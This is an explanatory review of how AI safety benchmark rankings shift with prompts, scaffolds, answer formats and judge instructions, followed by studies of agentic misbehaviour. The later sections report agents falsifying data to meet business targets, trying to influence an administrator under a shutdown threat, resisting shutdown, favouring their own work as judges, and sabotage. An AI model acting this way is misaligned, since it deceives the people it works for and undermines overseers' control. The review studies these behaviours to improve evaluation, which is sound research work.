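When Young tested guardrails on new prompts, several features of the prompts changed at once. A safety score also depends on whether the test is multiple choice, on the scaffold around the model, and on the judge that scores the responses. Several research teams varied these features in 2026. Some found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, and others found large changes.

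### New safety prompts and a mixed average

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) ranked 24 models on newly generated tests and compared the results with the models' ranks on fixed tests. The fixed ranking came from aiXamine, a public testing platform whose safety score is the plain average of its separate safety tests (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, *aiXamine*, 2026).

For the new safety test, a language model wrote harmful requests based on documented incidents involving AI, and automatic checks removed requests that were off topic or wrongly labelled. A judge model then decided whether each tested model had responded safely. The resulting ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the fixed test (Kendall's tau −0.016, 95% interval −0.394 to 0.360).

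The fixed average combines nine tests that measure two different things. Seven test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two are content-moderation tests, in which software scans the model's output for harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues averaged only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670 (interval 0.478 to 0.841).

Two tests out of nine can reverse a ranking if the models differ much more on those two. Suppose model J scores 98 on each of seven refusal tests and 80 on each of two moderation tests, while model K scores 94 and 99. J is better at refusing, but K has the higher average, 95.1 to 94.0. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models that refuse often give the moderation software little text to score, which lowers their moderation results.

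They also compared the new ranking with HELM Safety, another public set of tests, and regard the result as confirmation that mixing constructs causes the problem. The confirmation is weak, because HELM's full average, which includes a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), agreed with the new ranking slightly better than HELM's refusal tests alone did. On the ten models that both sets cover, tau was 0.60 for the full average and 0.51 for the refusal tests, a difference of two pairs of models out of 45. The main evidence against mixed averages therefore comes from aiXamine.

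The new ranking is at least reproducible. Deniz and colleagues generated the safety test three times, and the average tau between the resulting rankings was about 0.93. But an algorithm chose the prompts from a larger pool, so they are not a random sample of harmful requests. It favoured prompts that were difficult and that differed from the existing tests and from one another. It gave the most weight to prompts on which models disagreed, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that respond safely. This measure is largest when half of the models fail.

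Deniz and colleagues used one panel of models to choose the prompts and another for the final ranking, so they did not tailor the test to the models they ranked. The selection still widens the gaps between models, with 94% of pairs differing by more than one point on the chosen prompts, compared with 85% on random selections from the same pool. A model's score on this test is therefore not an estimate of how often it would refuse harmful requests in use.

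Google's Gemma-3 models show this effect. On the fixed tests, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 93.3% and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 92.2%. On the new prompts they scored 93.8% and 85.5%, so the gap grew from 1.1 points to 8.3. With about 1,770 new prompts, the standard error of the larger gap is roughly 1 point if the prompts are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the widening probably comes from choosing prompts on which models differ. Deniz and colleagues also read answers to a separate set of prompts and found that the larger model sometimes gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full.

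Rankings changed much less for hallucination. In the paper's main table of 14 models, the four that hallucinated least on the fixed tests kept the same ranks on new factual questions.

### Scaffolds with small average effects

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) publicly registered the main hypotheses, then tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third tests for *sycophancy*, or agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The last combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that sound alarming.

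There were three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results.

Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro. The table therefore omits Gemini and gives the percentage of safe responses across all four benchmarks for the other five models.

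| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Across the six models, map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points, and equivalence tests put both effects within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance.

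Adding a critic barely changes the average score, because DeepSeek and Llama 4 gain a little while GPT-5.2 and Mistral lose a little. But it reverses the order of four of the ten pairs of models in the table and ties a fifth. Map-reduce also reverses four pairs, although one of those gaps is only 0.3 points, and ReAct reverses one. All the reversals are among the four models that started within 6.4 points of one another, and Opus stays first throughout.

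The largest interaction occurred on the sycophancy questions. Under map-reduce, Opus's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, which narrowed the gap between them by 35.6 points. An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gives their scores without a scaffold as 49.0% and 11.0%, so Opus stayed ahead, but its lead fell from 38 points to 2.4.

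Gringras used Opus to build the testing software, which could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus lowers the average drop under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Multiple choice and open questions

Map-reduce may lower scores partly because it changes the format of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. When a model splits such a question, it usually leaves out the answer options, so each separate call receives an open question. Gringras looked for option markers in the text passed between calls and found them in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most 5 of the 125 to 150 inputs at each later position.

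This finding led to a further experiment, in which five models answered 220 items in both formats.

| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open question | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

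The gap on BBQ is much smaller than it first appeared. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* originally gave the multiple-choice score as 83.0%, which made the gap 16.2 points, but the October 2026 version gives 94.3%.

The question format can also change which model ranks best. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions and Opus on open ones.

However, the experiment changed the scoring method along with the format. Software read off the chosen option in the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open ones. A lenient judge would raise the open scores even if the models behaved identically. The drop on MMLU suggests that the judge was not lenient about everything, but it could still have been lenient about bias and strict about facts. Gringras accepts that the gaps reflect the whole procedure, including the scoring, and do not show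 a difference in the models' underlying safety.

A different scaffold, which gave the full question to three copies of the model and combined their answers, had almost no effect within either format. On multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe both with and without it. On open questions, 837 were safe with it and 843 without. This supports the idea that losing the answer options causes much of the damage under map-reduce, but does not prove it, because the two scaffolds differ in other ways.

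### The reliability of one overall safety score

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in Gringras's main results, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. (The earlier post gave 19.3% and 0.4%.) These percentages are a poor guide to how stable a ranking is, because neither includes interactions between models and conditions. The scaffold figure is small partly because it measures the average effect, in which Opus's losses and Llama 4's gains offset each other.

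Gringras also calculated a *reliability coefficient*, written G. It estimates how far differences in models' overall scores would carry over to other tests of the same general kind. In a simple version, let M be the variance of the models' true overall levels and let X be the variance of the interaction between model and benchmark. With k benchmarks,

G = M / (M + X/k).

A G of 1 means that the overall score would rank models the same way with any set of such benchmarks, and a G of 0 means that the score carries no information about the models' general level. Suppose the true levels have a standard deviation of 5 points, so M is 25, and a model typically scores about 17 points above or below its own level on any one benchmark, so X is 300. Four benchmarks then give G = 25/(25 + 300/4) = 0.25, and reaching 0.8 would take 48.

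The earlier post reported a G of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and concluded that no overall safety score built from these benchmarks had any measurable reliability. The interval was too wide to support that conclusion, because a true value of 0.75 would make the overall score fairly useful. An estimate of zero can also occur by chance when M is small or poorly measured. The current version of the paper reports a G of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

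The interval is wide because the study has only six models and four benchmarks. Even if each model's true level were known exactly, a variance estimated from six models would have a standard error of about 63% of its true value, assuming the levels are normally distributed. Gringras now claims only that the evidence does not justify using one combined score to decide whether to release a model. Showing whether such a score is reliable would require many more models and benchmarks.

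### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

The wording of a judge model's instructions also affects the marks it gives. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models respond to 400 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the responses 12 times, with different instructions each time. Half of the instructions told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for one overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm.

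The table shows each model's percentage of harmful responses. The averages are calculated from Zhang's 12 results.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 26.2 |

DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24.2 points even though its responses stayed the same. The ranking was much steadier, with an average tau of 0.89 between pairs of instruction sets, because strict instructions raised the rates of most models together. Only two pairs of models swapped places across the 12 sets of results. GLM-5 beat Sonnet under two sets of instructions, and Sonnet beat Kimi under one.

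A reader who compares scores from two papers may rank the models wrongly if the papers used different instructions. DeepSeek V3 scores 13.3% with the most lenient instructions, and Sonnet scores 21.9% with the strictest. From those two scores, DeepSeek would look safer, even though Sonnet did better under every set of instructions.

Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times to see how often two models would swap places under at least some of the instructions. GLM-5 and Sonnet did so in 83.6% of the samples, and Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%. DeepSeek almost always stayed last. The order of GLM-5 and Sonnet also depends partly on the judge's method. When the judge assessed claims separately, Sonnet's average harmful rate was 3.7 points lower than GLM-5's, but the two rates were practically equal when it assessed each response as a whole. Sonnet was judging its own responses, which complicates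 the comparison.

The average tau fell to 0.74 when Zhang used three judge models instead of one. Zhang also gave the judges different instructions, so the design doesn't show how much of the drop the models caused. Without human labels, the study can't show which instructions produce the most accurate marks.

### Choosing the implementation

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found less stable rankings among three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. They varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output, and the scoring method. They scored answers either by reading them from the model's text or by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer.

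Li and colleagues' grid has 612 cells, each giving one model's score on one benchmark under one combination of settings. Four benchmarks have 48 combinations per model, and the fifth, a bias test called CrowS-Pairs, has 12. For each pair of models, they counted the combinations in which the two models' scores fell in the reverse of their more common order. The table gives the count for the least stable pair on each benchmark.

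| Benchmark | Combinations | Combinations that reverse the usual order | Different orders of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 23 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 48 | 21 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 48 | 17 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest (over-refusal) | 48 | 14 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 3 | 3 of 6 |

An evaluator could therefore get any order of the three models on XSTest by choosing the settings. Some of these reversals occur because different settings measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed among the 12 combinations based on comparing probabilities, but 13 of the 36 combinations based on the written answer reversed the usual order of the least stable pair of models.

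Li and colleagues counted a reversal whenever the higher-scoring of two models changed, however small the gap. With about 295 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could be due to chance, so the counts do not measure how often one model is meaningfully better. Many reversals could still be real, because interactions between model and settings accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation in scores from written answers. The results cover only small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

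Not every setting mattered. When Li and colleagues stored the models' weights at a higher numerical precision, 17 of 18 rankings stayed the same.

### Why some rankings held and others changed

Zhang's models differed widely in average harmful rate. DeepSeek's was more than 16 times MiniMax's, and no set of instructions could close that gap. GLM-5 and Sonnet, which swapped places most often, were only 1.9 points apart on average. Li and colleagues chose three models of similar size, and four of the five models in Gringras's table started close together, so modest effects could reorder them. A tau from one study is therefore comparable with a tau from another only if the gaps between the models are similar.

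When models score near the ceiling, they produce too few failures to rank them reliably. The 94.3% and 99.2% on BBQ correspond to about 34 failures in 600 multiple-choice answers and 5 in 600 open ones. Five failures across five models can't show which is least biased. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high *saturation*, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish them well. A new set of prompts can easily reorder models on a saturated benchmark, because their original order was never well established.

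When a benchmark combines different kinds of harm, its overall score can be unstable even if most categories are stable. In Zhang's study, changing the judge's instructions shifted the rate of harmful responses by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by at most 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench and account for about four fifths of the change in the average harmful rate. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful, so the judge's instructions matter more there than for a request about chemical weapons. Reporting copyright separately would make the score for the other categories much steadier.

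Interactions were also larger for some changes than for others. A strict judge mostly penalised all the models, but map-reduce helped one model and hurt another on the same sycophancy questions. Deniz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether models would reveal personal data. GPT-5 mini never revealed it when asked to act as a database, but did so 93.4% of the time when asked to paraphrase a document. A test that used only one of these requests would give a very misleading estimate of how readily the model reveals personal data.

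### A crossed design for a safety benchmark

In a *crossed design*, the evaluator tests every model under every combination of settings, which makes it possible to estimate interactions. The evaluator works on one construct at a time, such as refusing harmful requests, and first writes a set of scenarios for it. The next step is to list the factors to vary and consider what each can affect.

| Factor | Example settings | What it can affect |
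|---|---|---|
| Wording | Polite, impatient, professional | The model's behaviour |
| Answer format | Multiple choice, open question | The behaviour and the marking |
| Scaffold | None, critic, map-reduce | The behaviour and the question that reaches the model |
| Judge | Two judge models with three sets of instructions each | The marking only |

With 90 scenarios, three wordings, two formats and three scaffolds, each model must produce 1,620 responses. The six judge settings add no responses, because every judge can mark the same ones. If 1,620 is too many, the evaluator can run six of the 18 combinations on each scenario and rotate them so that each combination covers 30 scenarios. This takes 540 responses per model. All models should get the same combinations on the same scenarios, to keep the comparisons paired.

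The smaller design detects only large interactions. If two models get different marks on a quarter of the responses, and the responses are independent, the change in the gap between the models from one scaffold to another has a standard error of about 5 points, so a change of 35.6 points would be obvious but one of 5 points would not. Cutting scenarios would be worse than cutting combinations, because with only two or three scenarios the evaluator could not tell whether impatient wording matters in general or only in those scenarios.

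To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the marking, the evaluator can turn each chosen option into a plain sentence and have the judge mark it like an open answer. People should also label a sample of responses from every format and scaffold. The evaluator can then pick the judge and instructions that agree best with the human labels before seeing the ranking, and use the other judges and instructions to check how much the result depends on that choice. Averaging over all the judges can't replace human labels, because the judges may all be too lenient.

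Scaffolds need different treatment because users encounter different ones. A company that will deploy a model with a critic scaffold needs the result for that scaffold, not an average that includes map-reduce. For wording, the evaluator should report the worst result as well as the average.

The analysis should report the gap between each pair of models for each construct and scaffold, with an interval from a template bootstrap or a mixed-effects model that treats scenarios as a sample. The evaluator should decide in advance how small a gap counts as a tie. The evaluator also has to test a scaffold for equivalence on each model separately, because Gringras's critic scaffold had almost no average effect but changed the order of several models.

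Reporting each construct separately also keeps a high score on one from obscuring a low score on another. On aiXamine, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.3% on the safety tests but refused about a third of the harmless requests in the over-refusal tests. A combined score can still separate models into broad tiers. When Deniz and colleagues re-ranked the models on aiXamine under 10,000 random sets of weights, models mostly stayed in the same tier, but their order within it depended on the weights.

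Before analysing the results, the evaluator should read some raw responses alongside their marks. Gringras did this and found that a fault in the software that extracts answers had created a false gap of 48 points. Checking the text that reaches each call in a scaffold will show whether the answer options are still there, and recording the exact model version behind every response will reveal a substitution like the one that led to the removal of Gemini's sycophancy results.

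## Testing agents for misbehaviour across families of scenarios

An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a command line, to carry out a task, and it can cause harm that nobody asked for. Unlike question-and-answer tests, safety tests for agents usually place the model in an invented scenario where it has a job to do and something to gain by misbehaving.

A single scenario can show that a model can misbehave, but not how often it does. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) includes two scenarios with almost the same task. In both, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results pass a statistical threshold, and writes a report. When the report was for a journal submission, the models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs, often by manipulating the data. When it was for a grant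 renewal, they misbehaved in 4.5%. With 12 models and two versions of each scenario, that is about 16 of 24 runs compared with one of 22. A researcher who had written only one of these scenarios would have reported either a widespread problem or almost none, depending on which one it was.

Li and colleagues suggest that models respond to the institutional setting. The two stories also differ in other details, so comparing them can't show which detail matters. To find out, an evaluator has to use one story as a template and change one feature at a time.

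| Parameter | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | A new policy fits the agent's original instructions | The policy contradicts them |
| Threat | The agent will stay in service | Managers plan to replace it |
| Opportunity | Someone else writes the report on its performance | The agent writes the report itself |
| Instructions | Reaching the target would be welcome | The agent must make sure the target is reached |
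| Industry | Insurance | Healthcare |
| Realism | Only the files that the plot needs | Those files among ordinary, irrelevant ones |

### AM-Bench: threats and opportunities

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies several of these features to study *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent chooses a harmful action rather than fail at its goal. Lynch and colleagues (2025) had tested for it with three scenarios, which Zhang and colleagues considered too few and too contrived.

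The scenario design borrows from criminology's "fraud triangle", which explains fraud by pressure on the person, opportunity, and rationalisation. For an agent, the pressure is one of five threats: to its continued operation, its goals, its reasoning ability, its tools, or its resources, such as data and computing power. The opportunity is one of seven kinds of misconduct, including deception and sabotage. In place of rationalisation, a judge model checks whether the agent's written reasoning shows that it understood the situation.

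Each of the five threats appears once in each of seven industries, which makes 35 scenarios. In one, an office assistant called ARIA learns from internal messages that it will soon be shut down and an administrator could extend its trial. The scenario tests whether ARIA does its routine work or tries to influence the administrator.

The researchers ran ten models 25 times on each scenario. They also ran versions without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses.

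| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
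| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Some threats produced higher rates of misbehaviour than these averages. The highest rate under any single threat was 84.6% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 52.6% for Grok 4.20 and 44.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero under every threat.

The last column is a control. If the judge had often mistaken innocent behaviour for misconduct, the rates there would have stayed well above zero after the threat and the opportunity were gone.

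Zhang and colleagues report that no two models have the same vulnerability profile, but they did not test this statistically. Each model's rate for a given threat is based on only seven scenarios, so the ten profiles would differ somewhat by chance. The versions without a threat give better evidence that models respond differently. Removing the threat lowered Gemini 3 Flash's rate by 19.5 points but raised GPT-5.4 mini's by 3.8.

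The design also makes it hard to say which threat is the most dangerous. The scenarios cover only 35 of the 245 possible combinations of threat, opportunity and industry, because the researchers left out pairings that seemed unrealistic. For example, the opportunity to manipulate an evaluation appears in three scenarios, and in all three the threat is to the agent's reasoning ability. If models misbehave often in those scenarios, either the threat or the opportunity could be responsible.

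The models' order was fairly steady across the versions. Three of the 45 pairs of models changed order between the full scenarios and those with only an opportunity. But all the versions use the same 35 stories, and new stories could change the order more. If a model's rate varies between stories with a standard deviation of 35 points, its average over 35 stories has a standard error of about 6 points, however many times each story is repeated. Treating Grok's 875 runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points, which is misleadingly small. The 3.2-point gap between Grok and DeepSeek-R1 is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on new stories, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be due to the choice of stories.

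### ODCV-Bench: targets that an honest agent would miss

The journal and grant scenarios come from ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule is the only way, or the easiest way, for an agent to reach a business target. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the other 25.

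Every scenario has two versions with the same files and tools. The *mandated* version tells the agent to ensure the target is met, and the *incentivised* version only explains why the target matters. Li and colleagues ran each of 12 models once on each version. Four judge models rated the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 5, and a run counted as a failure if its median rating was 3 or more. The median excluded any model's rating of its own run. The table gives failure rates, with intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole scenarios.

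| Model | Overall | 95% interval | Incentivised | Mandated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | See below | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 7.8–26.0 | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 10.0–33.8 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 13.8–37.5 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 16.2–42.5 | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 17.5–41.2 | 22.5% | 35.0% |
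| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 22.5–46.2 | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 35.9% | 22.4–49.4 | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 23.8–50.0 | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 30.0–57.5 | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 30.0–57.5 | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 48.7–76.2 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

The bootstrap can only return zero for Claude Opus 4.7, because the model had no failures to resample. Li and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit. With no failures in 40 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios in which the model would fail could still be as high as 8.8%.

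The outcome differed between the two versions of the instruction in 80 of the 473 pairs of completed runs. In 50 of these, only the mandated version produced a failure, and in the other 30, only the incentivised one did. Li and colleagues call the second pattern "proactive deception" and suggest that a blunt demand may trigger a refusal that a softer hint does not. They ran each version once, so some of the 80 differences may be ordinary variation between runs. They used a temperature of zero, but the *ReasonBENCH* study found that this does not remove such variation.

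The results support a few comparisons rather than a full ranking. Li and colleagues calculated paired intervals for five differences in failure rate, which they chose after seeing the results. Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often than Llama 4 Maverick, the next best model, and Grok 4.20 failed more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B tied, with an interval of 16 percentage points either side of zero. Seven models have overall failure rates between 21.2% and 36.2%, so most of their order is unsettled. Seven of the 66 pairs of models also swap places between the two versions of the instruction.

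There is a larger reversal between the two benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misbehaviour rate was 25.8 points higher than Grok 4.20's in AM-Bench but 19.1 points lower in ODCV-Bench. Both gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. Gemini may react more strongly to threats against itself, and Grok to business targets, but the benchmarks also use different judges, tools and temperatures, so the cause of the reversal is not yet known. Either benchmark can separate models with very high rates from models with very low ones on its own scenarios, but neither supports a stable ranking of agents by their general tendency to misbehave.

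### Bloom: scenarios written by a model

Writing 40 scenarios by hand takes a long time. Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating them, starts from a *seed*, a file that contains a description of the behaviour to measure, any example transcripts, and the settings. (Despite the name, it is not a random seed.) Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. In *understanding*, a model reads the description and examples and writes an account of what the test should measure.
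2. In *ideation*, a model invents scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, including the user, the instructions and the tools.
3. In *rollout*, a model plays the user and simulates the tools while the tested model responds.
4. In *judgment*, a judge model scores each transcript for the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

The same seed produces different scenarios each time. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, generating three sets of 100 scenarios for each combination of model and behaviour. The *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

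The models ranked differently depending on the behaviour. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking encouraged users' delusions in only 2% of transcripts, according to Anthropic, but its rates on the other three behaviours ranged from 42% to 74%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on delusions and sabotage, 10% on resisting shutdown, and 43% on favouring its own work when acting as a neutral judge. Claude Opus 4.1 resisted shutdown in 85% of transcripts. The sabotage test included an instruction to carry out a hidden harmful task, so it measured the model's ability and willingness to obey, not whether it would sabotage anything unprompted.

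The three sets usually gave similar rates, which suggests that 100 scenarios are a fairly good sample of what one seed produces. They are weak evidence of what another seed or scenario writer would produce. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions from the same description, GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats. The models under test also faced different scenarios, so comparisons between them are less precise than they would be if every model had faced the same ones. Bloom can give every model identical prompts, but only in tests with a single exchange.

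### Do Bloom's rankings hold when the settings change?

Gupta and colleagues checked this for four Claude models and one behaviour, favouring one's own work. They varied the number of examples in the seed, the length of the conversation, and how much reasoning the evaluating model did. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's W, which can compare more than two rankings and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). W was 0.66 across numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths and 0.38 across levels of reasoning. They describe the rankings as mostly robust to the first two changes, and Anthropic calls them "largely consistent" overall.

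That description is too generous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setting. If one of four models always ranks last, W is at least 0.6, and it averages about 0.7 when the other three are ordered randomly. Values of 0.66 and 0.63 are therefore no evidence that the order of the other three models is stable.

Gupta and colleagues state that Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased as the reasoning level changed, but the third value, a W of 0.38, is impossible if Sonnet 4.5 ranked strictly last for bias at all four levels. Ties, or a different measure for the ranking, might explain this. The safest conclusion is that Sonnet 4.5 was usually the least biased of the four models and that the rest of the order depended on the settings.

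### How repeatable are Petri's scores?

Petri, another Anthropic tool, is meant for exploration. A model called the *auditor* holds long conversations with the tested model, trying different approaches, and a judge scores the transcripts on 38 dimensions. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) examined whether Petri's scores are also consistent enough to compare models. They ran Petri 2.0 ten times in each configuration, on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. The tested models were small enough to run locally, and each had an ordinary version and a version altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests.

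Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two versions almost perfectly. It also depended more on the model under test than on the auditor or judge, and it stabilised within ten runs. Some other dimensions failed these checks, either because they measure something unrelated to safety or because the behaviour never occurred. An evaluator using Petri for comparison therefore has to pick the dimensions before seeing the results.

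The check for stability is weaker than it looks. Gautam and colleagues applied the same check to their own tool, SimpleAudit, by drawing smaller groups from the ten runs and measuring how far each group's average lay from the average of all ten. For ordinary models, the distance shrank from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. But the average of nine runs is always one ninth as far from the ten-run average as the omitted run is, and 8.3/9 is about 0.9, so the same shrinkage would appear for any tool, however noisy.

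The uncertainty of an average over new runs is a more useful figure. If the scores are roughly normal, a typical distance of 8.3 points implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for an average of ten runs, and about 5 for the difference between two models. Using more scenarios reduces this uncertainty. With 36 scenarios, two of the models tested with SimpleAudit had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points between runs, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 over ten runs. With either tool, detecting that a model no longer refuses requests is much easier than ranking two ordinary models.

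### Estimating a rate and searching for failures

To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator draws conditions according to stated weights and counts the failures. In a search, the evaluator instead looks for conditions in which the model fails. Searching finds more problems per test, which helps a developer who wants to fix them, but the share of tests that fail depends on how good the search is.

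Gautam and colleagues found that stronger auditors lowered the scores of safe and unsafe models alike. As the auditor, GPT-5 made nearly all of the safe models fail, which largely erased the differences between them. Developers need a strong auditor to find weaknesses, but it can make a careful model hard to distinguish from a careless one.

Bloom's elicitation rate lies between the two. It counts failures over a set of scenarios, but the ideation stage writes those scenarios to bring out the behaviour. Each conversation then continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. A rate of 10% on resisting shutdown therefore doesn't mean the model would resist in 10% of real shutdowns. Li and colleagues likewise state that ODCV-Bench cannot estimate how often incidents will occur in use.

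An evaluator can combine the two aims by searching in a controlled way. Suppose that 5% of conditions look risky, and that the model fails in 16% of those and in 0.2% of the rest. The true failure rate is

0.05 × 16% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.99%.

If the evaluator runs half of 300 tests on the risky conditions, about 24 tests, or 8%, will fail. The evaluator can correct the estimate to about 1% by calculating the failure rate for each group and applying the weights of 5% and 95%. The standard error is then 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for 300 ordinary random tests. This correction works because the evaluator knows how likely each condition was to be chosen. Those probabilities are unknown after an auditor's open-ended search, so the evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate the rate.

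### How many tests a rare failure needs

If a model fails in a fraction f of conditions, the chance that n independent random tests all miss the failure is (1 − f)^n. For a failure present in 1% of conditions, that chance is about 67% with 40 tests and about 5% with 300. To keep the chance of a miss at 5%, an evaluator needs roughly 3/f tests, so a failure in one condition out of 1,000 requires about 3,000 tests.

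Repeating a test does not add a new condition. AM-Bench runs each model 875 times but covers only 35 scenarios. If a failure is present in 1% of conditions, 35 random scenarios would miss it 70% of the time, while 875 would almost certainly catch it. Slightly altered copies of a scenario are not much better than repeats if the failure depends on the underlying story. At one setting, Bloom generates ten scenarios and four variations of each, and the resulting 50 tests may then catch such a failure little more often than the original ten would.

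Testers need to run each scenario repeatedly to distinguish rare failures that occur at random from those that always occur in certain conditions. A model may fail every time in 1% of conditions, or it may have a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in every condition. Both give an average failure rate of 1%. In the first case, someone who runs the same task 100 times will see either 100 failures or none. In the second, they have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing at least one failure. A company whose agent repeats one task all day needs to know which case applies, and it can't find out by running each scenario once.

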